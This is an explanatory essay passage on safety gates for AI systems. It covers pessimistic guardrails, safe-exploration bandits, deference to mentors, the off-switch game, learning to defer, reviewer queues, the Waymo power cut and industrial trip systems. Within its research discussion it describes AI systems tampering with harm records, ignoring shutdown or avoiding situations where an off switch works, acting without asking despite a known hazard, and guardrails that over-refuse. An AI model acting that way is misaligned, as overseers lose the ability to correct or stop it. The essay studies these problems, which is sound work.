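The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. The operator chooses an error probability δ and sets the share below δ times the prior probability of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk among the plausible theories then never falls below the true risk. The observations need not be independent, so the guarantee still applies when the agent's choices affect what it sees.

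For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler rule. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the highest product (theory C in the example), and uses that theory's probability of harm. With enough data, this value is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem gives no bound on how much data is needed.

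The guarantee is harder to obtain when the list of theories is long. In the paper's experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run, so safety conflicted directly with the agent's goal. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of how the rewards worked. With that many theories, a 5% error probability requires the share to be below 0.005%, so theories with very little support still count.

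Over 10,000 runs, a share close to 0 made the guardrail reject almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. A share close to 1 allowed frequent explosions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% risk. With intermediate shares, the guardrail performed much like a gate that used the average probability, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The experiment doesn't show that the pessimistic rule beats averaging. This simple setting favours averaging because the agent started with the correct prior, and the case for pessimism is stronger when nobody can trust the prior.

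Even a guardrail using the true theory allowed many explosions when the probability of harm was capped at 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one. The cap on each action therefore needs to depend on how many actions the agent will take.

Using the guardrail with a powerful AI system would also require expressing harm in a form that allows probability estimates. Exact posteriors are too hard to compute for realistic sets of theories. A neural network could approximate them, but the agent might then learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

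The agent might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory about actual harm and one about recorded harm fit the data equally well. If the share is small enough, both theories probably remain plausible. If tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

Overcaution may be the hardest drawback to reduce. Some simple theories that wrongly predict harm from harmless actions may remain consistent with any amount of data. Others would lose support if the agent tried those actions, but the guardrail blocks them. Bengio and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

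## Experiments that can do damage

The overcaution of Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is an example of a problem that arises whenever the only way to test an action is to take it. A doctor cannot try a new dose on a copy of the patient, so testing the dose may cause the harm that a guardrail is meant to prevent.

### When trial and error fails

The standard model of learning by trying is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. A common algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest upper bound. An option with few trials has a wide confidence interval and therefore a high upper bound, so it gets more trials. The average regret per round then approaches zero.

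This optimism is justified only if the loss from any one trial is limited. Suppose an agent tries ten kinds of repair, and a bad one loses at most 90 units. Trying each once loses at most 900 units, which is negligible if the agent goes on to make a million repairs. If one of the ten destroys the company, there are no later repairs to make up for it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible.

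Liaw and Plaut (2026) trace how this assumption enters the theory in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Research on bandits usually assumes that rewards are limited. In reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next, researchers usually assume that the world resets after each episode or that the learner can reach any state from any other. Some assumption is unavoidable, because if one untried option brings unlimited gain, another brings unlimited loss and nothing distinguishes them, the learner can only guess.

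### Spending only what the baseline has earned

One approach limits the total loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a web company that wants to try new page designs but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. The existing design is the baseline. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a budget and repeats four steps:

1. It computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on the average reward of each option.
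2. It picks the option with the highest upper bound as its candidate.
3. It adds up the lower bounds for every choice so far, including the candidate, and subtracts 90% of what the baseline would have earned over the same period.
4. If the result is zero or more, it tries the candidate. Otherwise, it uses the baseline.

Suppose the baseline earns 10 units a day, so the company must average at least 9. Each day on the baseline adds 1 unit to the budget. A new design might earn nothing, so the first day of testing could use 9 units, and the algorithm waits nine days before trying it. If later results show that the design earns at least 7 units a day, each further test uses only 2. The algorithm also revalues the earlier tests at 2 units each, which frees more of the budget.

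A simpler method would use the baseline until the budget could cover anything UCB might lose, and only then start learning. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret, while Conservative UCB only adds to it. For example, with four new options, a baseline reward of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a permitted shortfall of 10%, UCB's worst-case regret over a million rounds is about 2,000. Conservative UCB adds about 80, and the simpler method raises the total to about 40,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an added regret of roughly this kind. This added regret is inversely proportional to the permitted shortfall.

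*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that, in practice, conservative bandit algorithms often use the baseline for a very long time before they explore. A version that knew the true rewards had almost the same regret as UCB, so the revenue limit itself added little regret. Most of the increase came from cautious estimates of how much of the budget each test had used.

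A limit on the total also allows a very bad day if the company has built up a large enough surplus beforehand. This may be acceptable for revenue, but a hospital cannot offset one patient's injury against another's recovery. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires every choice to keep a set share of the baseline's reward. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) keeps a limit on the total but lets the expected loss against the baseline grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million then roughly doubles the permitted loss.

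### Expanding outward from safe settings

If every trial has to be safe, the learner can start from a setting that is known to work and gradually try settings further away. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced a method for doing this, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It applies to problems where similar settings give similar results, and it needs at least one safe starting setting, a minimum acceptable score, and a limit on how fast the score can change between settings (a Lipschitz constant).

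Suppose a server's performance score must stay at or above 50, and changing its timeout by one second changes the score by at most 4 points. At a timeout of 10 seconds, the lower confidence bound on the score is 62. Changing the timeout by up to 3 seconds can lower the score by at most 12 points, so every timeout from 7 to 13 seconds is safe to try. If a test at 13 seconds gives a lower bound of 58, the safe range extends to 15 seconds.

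Within the safe range, SafeOpt considers settings that might have the best score and settings that might enlarge the range, and tries whichever has the widest confidence interval. It therefore uses lower bounds to determine which settings it may try, and upper bounds to help choose among them. SafeOpt may never find the best setting overall. For example, if the best timeout is 30 seconds but timeouts of 16 to 20 seconds are unsafe, the safe range never expands far enough to include it.

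Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on records of 351 electrical stimulations, with 126 configurations, in rats with spinal cord injuries. A poor choice of electrodes can be painful. An ordinary optimistic algorithm soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the range it could reach. Others used SafeOpt on real machines, including small drones in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

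SafeOpt's guarantee also depends on valid confidence bounds, and computing them requires an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function, a measure of how irregular it is. Engineers rarely know this limit, so implementations have generally set the bounds at a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, such as 2 or 3. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences by running SafeOpt on a simulated function 10,000 times with each kind of bound.

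| How SafeOpt set its confidence bounds | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed multiple of the standard deviation | 2,862 |
| Formula with the correct norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5 (too low) | 1,338 |

The formula was supposed to keep failures to 1% of runs. Setting the norm very high doesn't solve the problem, because it can make the bounds so wide that SafeOpt never leaves its starting range.

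Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant, LoSBO, that decides what is safe without the norm. It takes each measurement, subtracts the largest possible measurement error and then applies the limit on how fast the score can change. If both limits are correct, every trial is safe. The statistical model only chooses among the safe settings, so a poor model wastes time but does no damage. Someone must know the limits beforehand, because estimating them from trials would require trials that are already safe. A server that runs out of memory, for example, could exceed the limit on the rate of change without warning.

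*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) maintains that methods relying on a limit on the norm can't currently ensure safety in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) makes some progress with an algorithm that estimates such a limit from data and comes with a proof of safety. But a finite set of measurements can't rule out irregularities between the measured points, so any such proof needs further assumptions about the function.

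### Exposing a little at a time

Staged trials limit damage by limiting how much the action can affect. If a faulty change would cause a loss of 90 units across 1,000 servers, it would cause a loss of only 0.9 units on ten. With an 80% chance that the change is sound, the expected loss from a ten-server trial is 0.18 units. If the trial is as accurate as the earlier test on a copy of the system, its information is worth 5.4 units.

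The size of the next stage should depend on how much the previous ones have revealed. If n servers run the change without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. An operator who can tolerate three failures per stage can then add another n servers, because even at that upper limit about three of them would fail on average. If the operator starts with three servers and doubles the total at each stage, the change reaches all 1,000 in ten stages. This works only if failures show up promptly and occur independently. A change that overloads a shared database once most servers are using it would pass all the early stages.

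The longer an operator will use the option it chooses, the longer it should test first. In *Committing Bandits* (2011), Bui, Johari and Mannor study a learner that can try several options, at a larger penalty per round, but must eventually commit to one. The best length of the trial phase grows with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. If the learner knows that the best option succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than any other, one of their algorithms tries each option about 920 times when there are 10,000 rounds and about 1,380 times when there are a million. In this model, however, the worst outcome of a trial is earning no reward.

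### A learner facing unlimited losses

Liaw and Plaut consider a learner whose losses have no fixed limit. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either executes an existing policy or abstains. Executing gains at most 1 unit but can lose any amount, while abstaining always yields 0. The policy works in a familiar situation, and a new situation's distance from it measures how unfamiliar the new one is. The learner again relies on a limit to how fast the reward can change with that distance.

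Suppose executing gains 1 unit at the centre, and the reward changes by at most 1 unit for each unit of distance. At a distance of 5, executing loses at most 4 units. At a distance of a million, it could lose almost a million units, about as much as the learner could gain in a million successful rounds. If such extreme situations are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, an algorithm that always executes in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

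Caution can't always solve the problem either. Suppose a learner faces 1,000 rounds, each with a situation at a distance of 1,000. Executing might gain 1 unit every time or lose 999 the first time, and the learner can find out which only by trying. If it never executes, it may miss 1,000 units. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average regret that approaches zero in such cases.

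Their algorithm limits learning to a trusted region around the centre. For T rounds, it works as follows:

1. It sets the radius of the region to the natural logarithm of T and divides the region into small cells.
2. If a situation falls outside the region, it abstains.
3. If a situation falls inside, it takes the average reward from earlier executions in that cell and adds a margin for noise and for differences within the cell. If the total is below zero, it abstains in that cell from then on.
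4. Otherwise, it executes the policy and updates the average.

For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8. In the example above, one execution near the edge of the region loses at most about 13 units, which later gains can easily make up for. Outside the region, the potential loss keeps growing with distance, so the learner doesn't execute there.

Inside the region, Liaw and Plaut's learner executes until there is strong evidence of harm, whereas the lower-bound gate executes only when there is strong evidence of benefit. The gate would never try a new cell, because a cell with no data has a lower bound as low as the worst possible loss. Suppose the learner has executed four times in a cell and lost 1 unit on average, with a margin of 1.5. The upper bound is still +0.5, so the learner tries again. If the average is the same after 16 executions and the margin has fallen to 0.75, the upper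 bound is −0.25 and the learner stops.

The extra losses can be worthwhile because the learner can use what it finds out in later rounds. Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of working in a cell, gaining 1 unit per use if it works and losing 5 if it doesn't. Executing it once has an expected value of 0.1 − 4.5 = −4.4 units. If one trial settles whether it works and the same situation will come up 1,000 times, the expected value of trying it is 100 − 4.5 = +95.5 units.

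### What the regret bound covers

With n features describing each situation, the expected total regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where L is the limit on how fast the reward changes and σ measures the noise. The first term covers learning inside the trusted region, and the second covers benefits missed outside it. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

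It can do so very slowly. Suppose the chance of a distance greater than r is 1/r. The learner then abstains in about 7% of a million rounds because the situation is too unfamiliar, and halving that share takes a trillion rounds. The first term is also large. Even with a single feature and constants left out, it is about 1.9 million for a million rounds, while a learner that always abstained could miss at most a million units. The actual regret may be much lower, but the bound is too loose to be useful at that scale.

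In simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, Liaw and Plaut compared their algorithm with always executing, always abstaining and a version of UCB. When extreme situations were common, UCB did very badly, while their algorithm kept regret low by abstaining in those situations.

The proof assumes that situations arrive independently from one unchanging distribution, that the learner knows the noise level, the number of rounds and L, and that abstaining is always safe. It also assumes that distance reflects how different two situations are, which would be false for a robot that treats a glass door as similar to an open doorway.

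Losses in this model are also irreparable only in a limited sense. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the learner can recover from any single loss given enough rounds. The guarantee therefore covers total regret but allows harmful executions inside the trusted region. An operator who considers a death irreparable no matter how many successes follow needs a different model, such as one with states the learner can never leave.

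### How abstaining can last forever

A learner gets no feedback when it abstains, so its estimate stays the same and it abstains again next time. In Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, this happens everywhere outside the trusted region and in every cell it has marked as harmful. If someone later fixes the fault that made a cell harmful, the algorithm will not detect the change.

One remedy is to expand the region after good results. If the lower bound on the reward in a cell is 0.5 units and the reward changes by at most 1 unit per unit of distance, executing within a distance of 0.5 can't be harmful. SafeOpt already does this. Liaw and Plaut suggest it for future work but have not proved a result for it. It wouldn't help in their example where every situation is far from the centre, because the learner would have no nearby successes to start from.

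The learner could also accept a fixed penalty to see an action's outcome without bearing the loss. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (Yang, Jin and Tan, 2024) studies this form of abstention. For example, an advertiser can pay a platform only for completed sales and still learn how well its adverts work there. The researchers note that abstaining without seeing the result would amount to skipping the round. Their model suits losses that someone can insure against. It suits physical harm less well, because the action still takes place and insurance does not undo an injury.

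### Asking a mentor

A learner can also defer, asking someone who knows what to do instead of trying a dangerous experiment. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the probability of avoiding it across all rounds. Small risks add up over many rounds, so the risk per round has to keep falling.

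The first proven result is that, in general, a learner must either keep asking the mentor in a fixed share of rounds or face near-certain catastrophe. The learner can bring both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks towards zero if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough for standard algorithms to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The learner must also be able to apply an answer to similar situations, and the mentor must say which action to take when asked. The proof compares the learner with the mentor, so matching the mentor is not safe if the mentor takes serious risks.

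Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent that can defer to a mentor. The agent keeps a set of plausible theories about the world and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring approaches zero.

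This guarantee holds only if the agent's possible theories include the true one and the mentor is ready to take over at any step. The mentor must also avoid disasters, because a disaster the mentor has already caused is no longer unprecedented. Both proofs assume that the mentor is available, but real people make mistakes and can answer only a limited number of questions.

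## Handing the decision to a person

What deferring to a person is worth depends on how well that person judges and how long the answer takes.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to disable its off switch. It models a robot whose goal is to benefit a person, but which is uncertain how much a proposed action would benefit her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. In this game, acting at once counts as disabling the off switch. Any gate that can execute, refuse or defer has the same three options.

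Let U be the action's utility to the person. Acting is worth E(U) on average and switching off is worth 0. A person who judges without error allows the action only when U is at least 0, so if her attention is free, deferring is worth

E[ max(U, 0) ].

max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be lower than the value of acting or of switching off. Deferring is strictly better than both if the action might help and might also harm. Its advantage over the better of the two is either the expected benefit of the actions the person would allow or the expected harm of those she would stop, whichever is smaller.

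For a server change with a 90% chance of being sound, the expected benefit (0.9 × 10) and expected harm (0.1 × 90) are both 9 units. Deferring is worth 9, while executing and refusing are both worth 0. At 95%, the reviewer would prevent an expected harm of 4.5 units, so deferring is worth 9.5 and executing is worth 5.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer misjudges a share e of the sound changes and the same share of the faulty ones. At a 90% chance of soundness, deferring is worth

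9(1 − e) − 9e = 9 − 18e.

Deferring is worth 7.2 units if the reviewer errs in 10% of cases, and nothing if the reviewer errs in half of them. If we subtract 1 unit for the reviewer's attention, which the table leaves out, deferring is worthwhile only when the error rate is below 44%.

| Chance the change is sound | Best option without a reviewer | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who errs in 10% of cases | Error rate at which deferring stops helping |
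|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 8 | 5.4 | 31% |
| 90% | 0 | 9 | 7.2 | 50% |
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 32% |
| 99% | 9 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 8% |

At 99%, the reviewer who errs in 10% of cases does more harm than good by stopping too many sound changes. A test with the same error rate would be useless but harmless, because the gate could ignore the result, whereas it has to accept the reviewer's answer once it defers.

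Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Someone who presses the switch at random has an s of zero, so deferring to her never helps. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

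Programming a robot to be more uncertain than the evidence warrants can make it defer more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the robot produces, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The value is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise model a person who has trouble telling similar options apart. She picks the better of two options 84% of the time when they differ by as much as the typical noise in her judgement, and 54% of the time when they differ by a tenth of that. They criticise an earlier analysis that treated an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst result. Neither model fits a reviewer who overlooks a fault because it is hard to see. Such a reviewer can misjudge a change that would lose 90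 units as easily as one that would lose 1.

### Objections to the game's assumptions

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small error rate can remove the reason to defer to a person. In its example, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel whose value to the traveller is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking a traveller who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Answers can mislead because the assistant mishears them or because people deceive themselves about what they want.

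One reply is that an assistant with good reason to think the person is mistaken should go ahead. Neth accepts this if the assistant's prior is reasonable. But the game was meant to make machines safe even when designers fail to specify people's preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences is probably just as hard.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a machine whose model of human preferences contains an error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game. In one example, a sign error makes the machine treat a loss of 50 units as a gain. The error is present in 10% of machines and matters half the time, so it causes an average loss of 2.5 units. The rest of the game can gain at most 2 units, so the game's expected value is negative. An off switch does not help, because the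 faulty machine calculates that it should ignore the instruction to shut down.

If the designers hard-wire the machine to stop when told to, the person can get 0.9 units on average. But a faulty machine will avoid the situations where the switch works if it can, and the expected value then becomes negative again. If the designers instead reward the machine for shutting down, a large enough reward makes a sound machine shut down too.

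The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned all it can from people no longer has a reason to ask them. This may be harmless if it has learned the right preferences, but all its theories of what people want may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only which colour people would like. Asking about the colour would not reveal that people don't want the paperclips.

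The game also lasts only one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers 100 rounds with two possible actions, one that loses 1 unit each time and one that gains 1. If the robot proposes the losing action and the person tells it to switch off, it does better by staying on and proposing the other one. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", solves this problem because she can then reject an action without ending the game.

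The same article partly defends the theory. An assistant that asks before picking up each mug would always defer, but nobody would want to use it. In the article's examples, many robots that break the strict rule still pause or wait for more information instead of carrying out the rejected action. This makes those examples less worrying, but Carey's faulty machine does carry out the harmful action.

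A more direct remedy is to stop relying on the machine's uncertainty to make it defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the task, so no expected gain from the task can outweigh it. It also proves an upper bound on the probability of violations, even when the machine learns its objectives imperfectly. As with a risk limit, the machine may have to obey a person who is wrong.

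### When the machine has information the person lacks

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that deferring can be a mistake even when the person reasons perfectly. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

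| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks but doesn't say which code it has. Running the code would lose 1 unit on average on version 1.0 and gain 2 on version 2.0, so the person should refuse on 1.0 and approve on 2.0. This plan gains 1 unit on average overall. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell her which code it has, she could approve only the two useful combinations, and the average would be 2.

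A request for approval should therefore include what the machine knows. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make it best for the machine to defer less.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which asking for approval wouldn't warn the operator of a danger. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way if the robot retrieves an item. The retrieval is worth 430 units if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the risk at 30%, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 units and would approve. Asking carries a penalty of 100 units and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot retrieves the item without asking and the stack falls.

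If the operator understood that the robot requests approval only when it has found a hazard, she would stop the retrieval. In the model, the robot cannot refuse by itself, though a refusal might also have prevented the accident. But the model's central problem can arise wherever a machine sends the same approval request for routine and dangerous actions.

### Referring the cases that people judge better

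A system that can refer only some cases to a person must choose which ones. Referring those it is least sure about may not help, because the person may find them just as difficult.

Suppose a system handles 100 cases of each of two kinds. On the first kind, the system is right 60% of the time and a person 50%. On the second, the system is right 90% of the time and the person 99%. If the system decides every case, 150 of the 200 decisions are right. Referring the first kind, where the system is less confident, lowers the total to 140. Referring the second kind raises it to 159.

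David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the name "learning to defer" in 2018 for training a system to make this choice. Its objective, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) writes it, is to minimise

E[ (1 − r) × 1(h ≠ y) + r × 1(m ≠ y) ].

Here y is the right answer, h is the system's answer and m is the person's. The variable r is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and 1(...) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The objective therefore counts the mistakes of whoever makes each decision. The best rule for a case with features x is to refer it when

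P(m = y | x) ≥ max_y P(y | x),

which means that the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. If errors differ in cost, the system should compare expected losses instead and add the cost of the person's time.

Training a system directly on this objective is difficult because a small change in the system usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, which gives the training algorithm no guidance. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag replace the objective with a smoother one that leads to the best rule given enough data and a flexible enough model. They point out that the method of Madras and colleagues lacks this guarantee. Another approach is to train the system without regard to the person, estimate how reliable the system and the person each are, and refer cases to whichever is more reliable.

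Training the system together with the rule for referring cases to a person can help when the system has limited capacity. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) uses a test in which a simulated expert is perfect on the first five classes of images and guesses on the rest. If there were ten equally common classes and the system got 80% of each right, referring the first five to the expert would bring the team to 90%. If the system then used all its capacity on the other five and got 90% of those right, the team would reach 95%, although the system alone would do worse than before.

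Results from medicine are promising. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC in *Nature Medicine*, a system that learns when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to refer a case to a clinician. On British breast-screening records, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two people read each scan and a further review settles disagreements. It missed the same share of cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The study used existing records, so it could not show whether clinicians would judge as well if they saw only the referred cases.

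A system also needs to keep finding out where it is wrong. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) studies an assistant that sees a junior doctor's diagnosis and can accept it, replace it or ask a senior doctor. The assistant learns the right diagnosis only when it asks. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 for asking and 1 for a wrong diagnosis. An assistant that minimizes immediate expected loss accepts any diagnosis it estimates is more than 70% likely to be right. If it wrongly estimates that a poor diagnosis is 75% likely to be right, it accepts the diagnosis without asking and never discovers the mistake. The paper's assistant therefore also takes into account how much the senior doctor's answer would improve its later decisions.

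### Approval without reading

A reviewer's overall error rate can be misleading about the value of their review. Suppose 90% of server changes are sound. If a reviewer misjudges 10% of the sound changes and 10% of the faulty ones, deferring to them is worth 7.2 units per change. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is also wrong 10% of the time, but lets every faulty change through, so deferring to them is worth nothing. After paying for the reviewer's time, the company is worse off than if it had refused every change.

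The high approval rate for Claude Code's requests doesn't distinguish these two reviewers either. An operator could tell them apart by adding proposals with known faults to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches, provided that approving one has no real effect.

Deferring less often may improve the reviews that remain. If someone has time to read 50 requests a day carefully and receives 500, the operator should send the 50 that would gain most from review. With the server's stakes and a perfect reviewer, a review adds 5 units for a change with a 50% chance of being sound, 8 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 0.9 at 99%, so changes near the break-even probability should go first. If reviews take different amounts of time, the operator should compare the gain per minute. A 90% case that takes three minutes gains 3 units per minute, while an 80% case that takes one minute gains 8.

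With several experts, the system must also decide who gets which case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains one model to predict whether a given expert will be right about a case. Past records usually show only one expert's answer to each case, so a separate model for each expert might have too little data. If the best expert for a case already has a full workload, the system should compare handing the case to the next-best expert with deciding it itself.

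### Queues

Waiting times rise sharply as reviewers approach full capacity. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 30 requests an hour, at two minutes each, and arrivals and review times vary at random. In the standard queueing model, requests wait an average of two minutes for review to start when 15 arrive per hour, 18 minutes when 27 arrive, and nearly an hour when 29 arrive.

The gate's thresholds should change with the wait for review, because a longer wait makes deferring less worthwhile. If delay raises the loss for a perfect review from 1 unit to 5, the range of probabilities in which the gate should ask about a server change shrinks from 10–98.9% to 50–94.4%. A gate with fixed thresholds keeps adding requests to a queue that is already too long.

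Estimates of average waiting time also assume that requests arrive independently. When one event causes many machines to send requests at once, a team that is large enough on an ordinary day can fall far behind. Suppose four people can together answer eight requests a minute, and requests start arriving at 20 a minute. After half an hour, 360 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 45 minutes.

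### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E and knocked out many traffic lights. News reports and videos showed Waymo driverless taxis stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights on while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained in a company post three days after the power cut that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. It had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to the company, but the power cut caused a spike in requests. The backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

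The company's account fits the reports of stationary cars, but the figure of 7,000 includes only successful crossings. It doesn't show how many cars got stuck or for how long, and the cars that crossed may have needed help.

Asking staff about a dark signal may be sensible on an ordinary day, when dark signals are rare and answers come quickly. During the power cut, the same rule led many cars to send similar questions to the same staff, and a car waiting for an answer could block the cars behind it. More staff would have shortened the queue, but keeping enough people ready for such a rare event would be expensive.

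Because the requests had a common cause, staff could have answered many of them with one decision. Once they knew that the power was out across a district, they could have told every car there to treat dark signals as four-way stops and to ask only about other problems, such as a police officer directing traffic. However, a wrong instruction would then have affected every car at once. Waymo announced a similar remedy, a software update that would tell its cars about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

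## Machines with a safe state and machines without one

A gate that refuses, or waits for an answer, depends on the machine being safe while it does nothing, at least temporarily. In safety engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without danger. A boiler is usually in a safe state once its fuel is cut off, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent because it cannot stop in mid-air.

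### Shutting down a plant

Many chemical plants have a shutdown system that works separately from the normal controls. When a reading such as pressure passes a set limit, the system trips, meaning it shuts the process down.

Engineers often build the refusal into the hardware. An electric current holds the fuel valve open against a spring, and the shutdown system cuts the current to let the spring close the valve. A broken cable or a power failure has the same effect. As a result, many faults that would have left the plant unprotected cause a needless shutdown instead.

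Tripping a machine into its safe state is itself an execution, so a needless trip is a false execution. Failing to trip when there is danger is a missed benefit, which may be the prevention of an explosion. If a needless trip loses 1 unit and a timely one saves 999, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 999), so the system should trip whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%.

Needless trips still matter because they stop production, restarting a plant can be dangerous, and operators who have seen many false alarms may be tempted to bypass the system. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, therefore requires engineers to specify the highest acceptable rate of needless trips as well as the safe state.

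### Two out of three

Suppose a single channel, meaning a sensor with its own electronics, fails to trip in 1% of emergencies and trips needlessly in 1% of months. Engineers can reduce either error by adding a second channel:

- If one vote out of two is enough to trip, the system misses an emergency only when both channels fail, which happens 0.01% of the time. But either channel can cause a needless trip, so the rate of needless trips rises to 1.99%.
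- If both channels must vote to trip, the two figures change places.

With three channels and a requirement for two votes, the system makes an error only when at least two channels are wrong. The probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%,

or about 0.03% for both kinds of error. A third channel thus improves on a single channel in both respects, which no change of threshold could do.

This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. In practice, a technician may miscalibrate all three sensors, or one blocked pipe may give them all the same wrong reading. Engineers usually allow for this by assuming that some share of each channel's errors, called the beta factor, affects every channel at once. An annex to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives values of roughly 1% to 10% for sensors. The table uses 10%.

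| | Fails to trip, independent errors | Trips needlessly, independent errors | Fails to trip, 10% shared | Trips needlessly, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Shared causes make the two-out-of-three system four times as likely to fail, and the one-out-of-two system eleven times as likely. IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four levels by their probability of failing on demand. A probability of 0.03% meets the third level, but 0.12% meets only the second. Adding more channels of the same kind would hardly help, because shared causes account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.12%. Making the channels different helps more, for example by measuring temperature as well as pressure.

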